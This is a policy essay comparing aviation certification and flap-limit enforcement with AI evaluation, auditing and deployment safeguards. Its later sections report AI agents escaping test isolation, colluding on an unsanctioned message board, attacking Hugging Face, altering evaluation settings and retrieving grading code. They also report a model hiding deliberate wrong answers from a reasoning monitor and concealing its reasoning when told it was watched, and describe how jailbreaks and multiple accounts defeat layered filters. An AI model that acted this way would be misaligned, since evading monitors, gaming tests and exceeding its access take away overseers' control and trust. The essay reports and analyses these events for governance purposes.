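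During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing told some of the FAA's certification staff about the change, and FAA pilots tested the system in flight. But the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need did not know about the change. The group deleted MCAS from its report, so airlines' manuals and training left it out. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

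In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aeroplane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft type within days.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In its final report of September 2020, a House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The committee described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that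 pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

Delegation was only part of the problem, because an FAA engineer in the same position would also have depended on Boeing to disclose the simulator result. Delegation was supposed to help with this by placing people who worked for the FAA close to the information, but it failed because they also worked for Boeing.

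Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face civil penalties if they knowingly withhold it. The FAA can still delegate work to company employees, but it approves each one, and companies may not interfere with their work. This makes it harder for a company to control what those employees tell the FAA. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must itself review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

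### What AI evaluators get to see

An AI developer typically chooses the evaluations, runs most of them, decides whether the model has reached a threshold and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. An FAA delegate at Boeing also judges the company's own work, but does so on the FAA's behalf and under rules the FAA wrote, and the FAA can withdraw the delegate's authority. A developer that judges its own model under its own framework has no equivalent of the FAA above it.

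Outside evaluators get access by agreement, and that access varies. AISI tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards turned off, while METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data but did not try its unreleased models. Neither AISI nor METR could have prevented a release.

The US government also has a voluntary arrangement, which the White House reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. Developers may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a personal blog post (Goryachev, 2026). The threshold is classified, unlike a flap speed limit, which is printed on a placard. If a company releases a model without government testing, the public can't tell whether the model was above the threshold.

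Thirty days is very short by aviation standards. The FAA took about five years to certify the 737 MAX, 60 times as long, and certifying an entirely new type takes five to nine years. Much of that time is spent designing and building the aircraft, so the ratio overstates the difference in scrutiny.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's hardest network took 42.6 hours. To complete 300 runs of that length within 30 days, testers would need to keep about 18 going at once:

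300 × 42.6 / (30 × 24) ≈ 18

That is feasible with enough computing power. But more computers would not speed up an experiment in which novices practise laboratory techniques with and without a model's help, and it could easily outlast the window.

### Auditors by 31 December

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to adopt internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no enforcement mechanism.

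The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the White House task force on AI agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it plans to introduce controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for setting "minimum internal standards" for the controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

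The auditors may therefore be in place a month before there are any standards to audit against, and each company will have its own standards. In aviation, the FAA agrees on the criteria with the manufacturer before testing begins. The AI auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the published commitments do not require a company to delay a release until the audit is finished.

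The deadline could still be useful. An auditor with good access might discover that a company's monitoring doesn't work, and the board would find it hard to ignore a written report of the failure. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit's value depends largely on what the contract allows the auditor to see and publish.

### The dispute over the federal testing centre

The nearest US equivalent to the FAA's certification service is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests models but cannot approve or reject them.

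In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, published as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It adds that the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform.

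Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, and both outcomes are possible.

The FAA is also part of the executive branch, and the president nominates its administrator, but its findings have other protections. The administrator serves a five-year term, and the agency judges aircraft against published rules, so a manufacturer or a foreign regulator can often spot a finding that does not fit the rules. The testing centre has no comparable rules for AI models. If it also publishes no reports, outsiders are unlikely to notice that someone has softened a conclusion.

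The centre needs money as much as it needs independence. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, its whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. A bill drafted in the House would provide about $100 million a year.

### OpenAI's evaluator and Anthropic's

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for federal regulation in June 2026. Both want outsiders to test the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen after a bad result.

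| | Aircraft type certification | OpenAI's proposal | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The FAA and its delegates | The federal testing centre, plus private auditors | At least one qualified outside evaluator |
| When | Before the type enters service | Before public release, within a deadline | Regularly |
| If the check is late | The aircraft waits | The developer may release the model | An agency could seek penalties or a ban on further releases |
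| If the result is bad | No certificate | The developer decides, and publishes its response | An agency could seek penalties, a ban on further releases or limits on existing models |

Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would keep the final decision but would have to disclose what the centre found. OpenAI argues that evaluation should not hinder gradual releases, which it considers beneficial, and that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. The plan also avoids giving a government office the power to suppress a product for political reasons, and the dispute over the centre makes concern about such suppression reasonable.

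In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that an evaluator with no power to withhold permission is not a gate. Disclosure and liability may be enough for most harms, but they are much weaker against a catastrophe because a lawsuit afterwards does not undo it.

Khan also criticises the deadline. Suppose the centre can run two evaluations at a time, each takes 30 days, and the law allows 60 days. If six developers submit models in the same week, the centre will finish four in time, and the other two developers can release their models without an evaluation. The rule is therefore weakest when developers submit many models at once. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In aviation, a manufacturer has no equivalent right to start deliveries if the FAA is too busy to finish its review.

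Under the framework from Anthropic (2026), the evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer. They would see the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, get access to its most capable models and receive reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review that covers whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The developer generally could not restrict what they wrote, apart from confidential information.

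Anthropic also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random. A shared industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator would lose income by criticising a particular company. Under OpenAI's annual audits, by contrast, the developer would hire its own auditor.

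Under Anthropic's design, the developer would publish a risk report every six months and the evaluator would review the most recent one, but the framework does not require a review before each new release. An unsafe model could be in use for months before an outsider assessed it. Unlike OpenAI's evaluator, which would review models at the right time but have no power to stop anything, Anthropic's could trigger a ban but might review a model late.

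The evaluator's judgement would also matter a great deal under one of Anthropic's suggested limits on government power. The agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or the evaluator, and not on its own assessment of the risk. This would restrain a politicised agency, but if a properly qualified but lenient evaluator missed a danger, the agency might have no grounds to intervene.

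### What AI regulators could copy now

Some parts of aircraft certification could be applied to AI with little new science. A regulator could require developers to write down their tests and pass marks before they have the results. For example, a plan agreed in advance would have set a minimum refusal rate for Astra.

Regulators could also copy the inspection that compares a prototype with its drawings. An evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the parameters of the model it tests, then check that the developer releases the same version. The fingerprint would change if the developer retrained the model even slightly, so the regulator would need a rule about which changes require a new test. Safeguards that run outside the model would need a separate check.

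The disclosure duty that Congress imposed after the 737 MAX crashes would work well for frontier AI too. A developer would have to tell its evaluator about late changes to the model and any internal result that contradicted its safety case, and would face penalties for knowingly withholding either. This would not require agreement on how dangerous a given capability is.

Compliance methods are much harder to copy. According to the National Academies, most FAA offices rely on methods that developed over years or decades, and even the FAA struggles when a technology does not fit them. Its rules for aircraft engines date from 1965 and were written for engines that burn fuel. In 2020, a company applied to certify an electric motor for small aircraft, and the FAA's proposed special conditions were still out for public comment in 2024, a delay long enough to make an AI model obsolete.

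One alternative is a performance-based standard, which specifies a result and leaves the method open. The FAA once required aircraft to carry particular navigation radios, but it now approves navigation systems according to how precisely they can locate the aircraft. The change worked because engineers can measure position error in metres. A rule that a model must not significantly help a novice build a weapon is also performance-based, but regulators have no agreed unit for measuring that help.

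People who could do the checking are also scarce. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and Khan doubts that many third parties are qualified to audit frontier AI. Because only about five companies develop frontier models, Khan suggests that the government could assess them directly, without first building and certifying a private industry of assessors. That could be faster, and developers would not be paying their own examiners. The government would still have to recruit many of its experts from those developers, at lower pay, and keep them from judging their former colleagues' work.

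## What happens when an aircraft exceeds its flap speed?

An aircraft that exceeds its flap speed typically comes to no harm. An alarm sounds, the crew slow down or retract the flaps, engineers inspect the aircraft after it lands, and it goes back into service. The regulator can fine the pilot or suspend their licence, but aviation depends more on finding out about exceedances than on punishing them.

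### The law behind the placard

Section 25.1563 of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to install the placard, with speeds for the take-off, approach and landing positions. Section 91.9, the FAA's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* (2022), prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft "without complying with the operating limitations" in its approved manual, markings and placards. The rule includes no tolerance, so a pilot who exceeds the limit by one knot has broken it.

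The FAA can respond with a civil penalty or with action against the pilot's certificate, according to Angle of Attack's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a commentary on the regulations. FindLaw's *Hinson v. National Transportation Safety Board* gives an idea of how severe such action can be, although it is not evidence about flap speeds. The FAA ordered a 90-day suspension of a pilot's certificate, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reversed it. Pilots can appeal to the NTSB because US law makes the FAA the regulator and enforcer and the NTSB an impartial adjudicator, as the U.S. Court of Appeals explains in *FAA v. Merrell*.

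### Warnings and automatic protection

The airspeed indicator is the pilot's first defence against exceeding the flap speed. On light aircraft, the top of a white arc on the dial marks VFE, as Denk notes in a personal blog. The arc can show only one upper limit, so an aeroplane with several flap speed limits, such as the Cessna 172R, also needs a placard.

An alarm sounds when an airliner exceeds the speed limit for its flap position. In September 2012, a Jetstar Airbus A321 was climbing away from an abandoned landing at Cairns, Australia, when it exceeded its 215-knot flap limit by about 5 knots and the overspeed warning sounded. The captain moved the flap lever from position 2 to position 1, which raised the limit to 235 knots and silenced the alarm, then engaged the automatic thrust control, which slowed the aircraft. Engineers found no damage, according to AeroInside's *Jetstar A321 at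 Cairns on Sep 3rd 2012, flap overspeed during go-around*.

Some aircraft can protect their flaps without the crew's help. Flap load relief moves the flaps to a smaller angle when the speed gets too high. The A320's automatic retraction at 210 knots works this way. Other systems control the speed instead, such as the automatic throttle on some older Boeing 747s, which helped keep the aircraft below the flap limit.

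These protections can fail unnoticed. In August 2022 a Challenger 604 business jet had just left Farnborough, England, and was flying faster than its flap limit when its flaps fully extended by themselves. The crew turned back and landed safely. FlightGlobal reports that a protective circuit should have stopped the flaps within 3 degrees of the selected position. It did not, because a relay had failed. AIN's *Cause of Challenger's Uncommanded Flap Failure Unknown* says the fault had been present for at least the previous 64 flights.

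The flight recorder held the data from those 64 flights, and on every one the flaps had retracted at half their normal speed, but nobody had acted on this symptom of the fault. During later maintenance, the operator found slow flaps on two more of its Challengers, according to *Bombardier CL-600-2B16 (604), D-AAAY* (2024), a report by the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigators.

### Seventy-two knots over the limit

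Sargeant and Quinn describe a much larger exceedance in *Flap limit speed exceedence on departure from London Heathrow*. Sargeant worked for Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation and Quinn for Qantas, the airline involved.

On 26 March 1990, a Qantas Boeing 747 left Heathrow for Bangkok. Engineers had cleared it to fly with a broken automatic throttle, so it had no automatic protection against flying too fast with the flaps extended.

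The crew were navigating by a radio beacon whose frequency had recently changed. They did not know about the change, although they had notices of it on board, and the old frequency gave them a plausible but wrong bearing. At about 5,000 feet, the captain gave up his seat so that a junior pilot could gain experience. As the two changed places, air traffic controllers told the crew that they had passed four miles south of the beacon, and at around the same time lifted a 250-knot speed restriction. The first officer, who was flying, let the aircraft accelerate while he worried about navigation and helped the junior pilot with the radio.

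The flaps were still in position 1, which had a limit of 275 knots. The aircraft stayed above that speed for nearly three minutes and reached 347 knots before the flight engineer noticed. None of the other four people in the cockpit had spotted the problem. The first officer retracted the flaps immediately, then realised that he should have slowed below 275 knots first.

The crew thought they had been flying at about 300 knots, and the flight engineer logged an exceedance of 25 to 28 knots. The recorder showed 72. If the load coefficient stays the same, the two figures imply very different loads relative to the load at the limit:

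Highest speed implied by the log: (303 / 275)² ≈ 1.21

Highest speed on the recorder: (347 / 275)² ≈ 1.59

The second figure is above the safety factor of 1.5. At 347 knots, the worst gust or manoeuvre the designers allowed for could therefore have loaded the flaps beyond their ultimate load.

Engineers in Bangkok relied on the log, which showed an exceedance of less than 30 knots, so Boeing's procedure did not require them to inspect the fuse bolts. These bolts break first in an overload to protect the structure around them. Qantas later obtained the recorder data and contacted Boeing, which told it to inspect the bolts. Engineers checked five immediately and the rest the following week, and found no damage. The aircraft had probably not met the gusts or manoeuvres that the designers allowed for.

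The captain had assumed that engineers would read the recorder when they saw the log entry, so he had not filed a safety report. The recorder did correct the crew's estimate, but only after engineers had completed the lighter inspection.

### How often it happens

In May 2018, the crew of a Jetstar A320 approaching Sydney set the altitude they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing. One of them also pulled the altitude selector by mistake, which switched the aircraft from descending to climbing mode and increased the thrust, but neither pilot noticed.

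*Flap and landing gear overspeed during go-around involving Airbus A320, VH-VQL* (2019), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes an aircraft that first exceeded a flap limit by 2 knots. The crew then abandoned the approach but did not raise the nose far enough, and the excess reached 8 knots. The first officer began retracting the flaps, but the aircraft kept accelerating and was 24 knots above the next limit by the time the flaps were in. The captain said he had been slow to intervene because he thought highly of the first officer's experience. The airline, Jetstar, investigated internally and reminded its crews to monitor the display that shows which automatic mode is active.

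| Flight | Limit (knots) | Highest excess (knots) | Increase in dynamic pressure | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 747, 1990 | 275 | 72 | 59% | None |
| Jetstar A321, 2012 | 215 | 5 | 5% | None |
| Jetstar A320, 2018 | 230 | 24 | 22% | None |

Investigators write reports on the more notable exceedances, so these cases are a poor guide to how common exceedances are. Routine monitoring is a better one. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2010 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report* covers a group of business jets that numbered 46 by the end of the year. They exceeded flap speed limits 72 times, accounting for 81 per cent of the breaches of aircraft limits the programme detected. Only three of the 72 fell into the more serious of the programme's two categories. The *2009 Annual C-FOQA Statistical Summary Report* lists 48 flap exceedances among 27 jets, one of them serious.

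That is between 1.5 and 2 exceedances per aircraft each year. The true rate was probably higher because some of the jets joined partway through the year. The figures may not apply to airlines, whose crews fly different aircraft under different procedures.

Pilots probably break the flap speed limit more often than other limits because they come close to it on almost every flight, first while accelerating after take-off and again while slowing to land. They rarely have a reason to approach the maximum altitude. A limit that pilots break fairly often can still protect the aircraft if most exceedances are small and the structure has enough strength in reserve.

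### Why regulators give up some of the evidence

Many operators analyse recorder data from ordinary flights rather than waiting for a crew to report a problem. A crew may not know that they flew too fast with the flaps extended, or may misjudge the speed, according to *Case Studies of Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Programs*, published by the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA). Engineers can use the recorded data to determine whether the aircraft needs an inspection and how thorough it should be.

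The data can also save money. In one case described by NBAA, an air ambulance helicopter swung sharply sideways because of an autopilot problem. Without the data, the operator would have faced a $400,000 inspection of the tail boom, and possibly its replacement, with the helicopter out of service for at least two weeks. The recording showed that the movement had been less severe than feared.

Pilots and airlines would be less willing to collect this data if the regulator could use it against them. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) therefore added section 13.401 to the federal aviation regulations. Under this rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved monitoring programme in enforcement action against the operator or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". This protects a pilot who drifts 8 knots over the limit while distracted, but not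 one who does so on purpose to save time.

US operators do not have to run a monitoring programme or get the FAA's approval for one, but only an approved programme brings the protection, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*. Elsewhere, non-punitive monitoring was due to become an international standard for operators of some commercial aircraft from January 2005, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004).

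Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. As Angle of Attack explains, section 91.25 bars the FAA from using these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The protection does not cover accidents or criminal offences. Both rules protect only particular sources of information, so the FAA could still act on an exceedance using evidence it obtained independently.

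The public learns less under this arrangement. The U.S. Code limits the disclosure of monitoring data and voluntary safety reports, and the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) applies similar protection to data the agency receives. Outsiders usually see only summaries that do not identify the operators, such as those from the Flight Safety Foundation. The regulator accepts less punishment and less openness in return for learning about problems it would otherwise miss. This works best when most breaches are accidental, because the person responsible usually wants to avoid repeating them.

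### The dispute over TWA Flight 841

Recorded data can settle a dispute only if the recorder measures the right things. The recorder on TWA Flight 841 did not, and people still disagree about what happened.

The case concerns slats, which extend from the front edge of the wing and let it meet the air at a steeper angle before it stalls. On the Boeing 727, one lever normally controlled both flaps and slats, and selecting 2 degrees of flap also extended four of the eight slats. Slats have their own limits, and TWA's handbook set a maximum of 240 knots and 25,000 feet with them extended.

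On the night of 4 April 1979, a 727 with 89 people on board was cruising over Michigan at 39,000 feet and about 250 knots when it began to shake and roll to the right. It rolled completely over twice and fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds. A slat tore off the right wing during the dive. Captain Harvey Gibson regained control and landed in Detroit. Eight passengers had minor injuries.

The NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-31, N840TW, Near Saginaw, Michigan* (1981) concluded that the crew had tried to extend the flaps by 2 degrees without the slats, probably to improve the aircraft's performance. According to the report, four slats came out, and one that was already misaligned stuck when the crew retracted them. The NTSB also blamed Captain Gibson for responding too late to the roll. The crew denied touching the flap controls. *Case Study TWA 841* (Albright, 2015) explains why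 a crew might have tried this. The 727's flaps moved a long way backwards before they moved down, so a small extension without slats would enlarge the wing with little change in its curvature.

The flight recorder stored only airspeed, altitude, heading and vertical acceleration, not the position of the slats or the lever, so investigators worked largely by elimination. In most of the scenarios they considered, the slat could have extended by itself only if at least two parts of the mechanism had failed. The air was also pressing the slat shut with about 700 pounds of force. Investigators found no evidence of such failures, although parts of the mechanism were missing.

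The investigators also arranged for Boeing to extend the same four slats on another 727 in flight. That plane lost speed at almost exactly the same rate as Flight 841. Both planes' recorders showed vibrations at about six cycles a second, but that was roughly the fastest vibration either could register, so this match is weaker evidence than it appears.

The cockpit voice recorder might have helped, but 21 of its 30 minutes were blank. Gibson said he usually erased the tape after a flight but could not remember doing so this time. The tape kept only the last half hour, so even a full recording would not have included the start of the dive. The NTSB still thought the crew's later conversation could have provided clues, and said it could not ignore the erasure.

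Learmount sets out the pilots' union's objections in Flight International. The union blamed a broken bolt in the right aileron, one of the panels that control roll, combined with a fault in the automatic rudder control. It said an extended slat would probably have broken off early in the dive rather than near the bottom. It accused the NTSB of blaming Gibson for the blank tape without checking how damage to the aircraft might have affected the erasing mechanism. The NTSB had tested the voice recorder in the aircraft and found no fault. It had also considered the broken bolt and concluded that the crew would still have had enough control to keep the wings level at first.

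Francis McAdams, one of the three NTSB members who approved the finding, did so "reluctantly". He objected that the board had rejected the crew's sworn testimony without giving them a chance to respond to all the evidence, and he thought Gibson had reacted quickly and reasonably. Gibson later asked the NTSB to reopen the case, and it refused. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction to review the refusal, in a decision published by Leagle. Air Facts Journal's *The NTSB Got It Wrong on TWA Flight 841* still disputed the finding in 2025.

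The NTSB may well have been right, but it inferred what somebody did with the controls from the movements of the aircraft. A recording of the lever and slat positions would have settled much of the dispute. On the Jetstar A320 in 2018, the recorded data indicated that one pilot had pulled the altitude selector, although neither pilot had noticed the effect.

### What keeps pilots within the limit

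Fear of a fine is probably a minor reason pilots obey flap limits. They can check their speed against the placard at any moment, and they are on board, so a flap failure would endanger them too. Neither fact helps much when nobody is looking at the instruments, as on the Qantas flight. In such cases the airline can get the speed from the recorder and knows who was flying, and engineers can look for damage before it causes an accident.

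An inspection can miss damage if engineers look in the wrong place. In April 2022 a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 tended to roll to the right after take-off because a flap on its left wing had not fully retracted. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found several cases of cracked or broken flap parts on 737s in a place the detailed inspection did not cover. According to FlightGlobal's *Virgin Australia ATR operated 13 sectors with damaged tail*, an ATR 72 made 13 flights with structural damage to its tail that a full inspection may have missed.

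Enforcement is weakest in light aircraft, many of which have no flight recorder. Suppose a pilot flying alone lets a Cessna 172R reach 100 knots with full flap, 15 knots above the limit. The dynamic pressure is then about 38 per cent higher than at the limit:

(100 / 85)² ≈ 1.38

Section 91.9 applies to this pilot as well as to an airline captain, but the FAA would struggle to prove a violation, and a mechanic would have no reason to inspect the flaps unless the pilot mentioned the overspeed. Pilots who own their aeroplanes have a strong incentive to get them checked, but one who has rented an aeroplane for an hour might prefer to avoid the bill and leave the risk to the next person who flies it.

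## What can keep an AI deployment within its limit?

A developer that hosts its own model can check who is using it, block dangerous requests and answers, review usage afterwards, fix weaknesses as people find them, and withdraw the model. These controls make misuse slower and harder, but determined users sometimes get past them. They have no effect on copies that people have downloaded, and a developer may not turn them on when it tests a model internally.

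### Controls on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can intervene in every request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of control. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. A fast filter picks out conversations about biological, chemical or cyber threats and passes them to a slower model, which can block an answer. In higher-risk uses, a detector also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it.

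OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors, and may put them on stricter settings, suspend them or ban them. A round-the-clock team investigates newly discovered ways past the safeguards. Its fixes can reach every user at once, whereas somebody has to modify each aircraft separately. But Lee and colleagues point out that a hosted model may change without notice to the companies building products on it, which undermines any safety assessment of the earlier version.

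The detector that pauses an answer resembles flap load relief because it acts without the user's help. A separate monitor is roughly equivalent to the overspeed warning. It checks for signs that the model is exceeding its user's instructions, for instance by making destructive changes nobody asked for. In some products, it also pauses the task and asks the user whether to continue. A warning like this helps only if the user wants to stay within the limit. Pilots almost always do, but a user trying to attack a power grid does not, so preventing misuse depends on controls that the user cannot override.

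Unlike wind gusts, people who misuse a model search for the weakest point in its protection. They write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They may also split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions or accounts.

Layers of protection help most when they fail on different requests. Take the jailbreak test in which Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, and suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of the rest. The share that gets past both is:

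0.085 × 0.10 = 0.0085, or 0.85 per cent

But if every disguise that works on the model also works on the filter, the full 8.5 per cent gets through. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its filters so that the two are less likely to miss the same disguises.

Even 0.85 per cent is a lot if an attacker can keep trying. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

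1 − 0.9915²⁰⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

If OpenAI bans the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 8 per cent, but an attacker who can open 20 accounts can still make all 200 attempts. Identity checks make each new account harder to obtain, so they make the filters more effective. Real attacks would not follow these figures closely, because OpenAI's test used prompts designed to beat earlier models and a serious attack usually needs more than one forbidden answer.

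Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used at least 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time on an automated search for jailbreaks. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These results are encouraging, but they do not give a failure rate of the kind that aviation requires for automatic devices. If someone discovers a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the safeguard has a hidden fault, like the relay fault on the Challenger that went unnoticed for at least 64 flights.

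Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3 per cent of harmless ones. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests Astra would refuse about 83 harmful ones and 4,700 harmless ones, or about 57 harmless requests for every harmful one.

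### Different access for different users

Developers can reduce this drawback by giving more freedom to people who can show a legitimate need. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models and offers its Fable models to the general public. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes Mythos as Anthropic's most cyber-capable model and reports that the company released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

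OpenAI also varies what a single model will do. Its restricted cyber programme, Daybreak, gives verified security organisations and professionals a more permissive setting called Daybreak Blue.

| Setting | Who gets it | What GPT-6 Astra will do |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refuse most security work that could also help an attacker |
| Standard | General users | Complete 2.4% of test tasks that involve demonstrating an exploit, and 7.4% of those that involve simulating an attack |
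| Daybreak Blue | Verified defenders | Complete 92% and 76.9% of the same tasks |

Daybreak Blue has limits too. With it, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

These settings resemble flap positions more than most AI safeguards do, because there are only a few and OpenAI can test each one. But unlike a pilot, who has nothing to gain by lying about the flap position, an attacker could gain a lot by posing as a defender or stealing a defender's account. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

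Varying the settings is also riskier than giving the public a less capable model that lacks the blocked abilities, because a jailbreak might get past Astra's standard setting and bring them out.

### Did OpenAI keep within its own limit?

OpenAI has rated two models Critical for cybersecurity: GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards, and to reduce the risk sufficiently before release.

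OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra after its warning of 7 August. According to its account of the release, it restarted a large paused training run on 28 August, with new security requirements in place. It formally rated Astra Critical four days later.

If the duty to halt began with the formal rating, OpenAI can argue that it complied, because the new safeguards were already in place. If the duty began when OpenAI first suspected a Critical capability, it did not comply, because it kept developing the model while still working out what safeguards were needed. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a halt that begins only when the safeguards are ready would never pause development.

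For the release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's training against jailbreaks, restricted its advanced cyber functions and added the monitor for unauthorised actions. It also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

In one test, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately give wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor reading its written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

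If testers find that a Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the framework requires the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's main response is that Astra rarely breaks safety restrictions unless someone tells it to. That is relevant, but in another test OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and Astra revealed less of its reasoning without being told to. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attack, so it is a much better safeguard than one that reads only the reasoning.

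The monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions does not cover one of the interfaces that let other software use Astra, and some tasks on another cannot be paused automatically. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

OpenAI probably met the condition for release as written, mainly because the condition lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. An internal safety group made a recommendation and the company's leaders decided, using a report that the public can see only in summary. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had also failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

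Under the rule c ≤ C(s), safeguards that were enough for GPT-6 Astra may not be enough for GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network in about a third of the time.

### Harm before release

A limit that applies only at release cannot prevent harm during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had not released the model involved, a different model from Astra.

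METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

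OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and other work for longer. California later sued the company. Axios reports that after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents were running without them. In an evaluation without safeguards, a model has its full abilities and protection is at its weakest, so the test environment has to be isolated well enough to compensate for the missing safeguards.

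Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered most dangerous. It now monitors all trial-and-error training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power this work needs. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they must pause the work.

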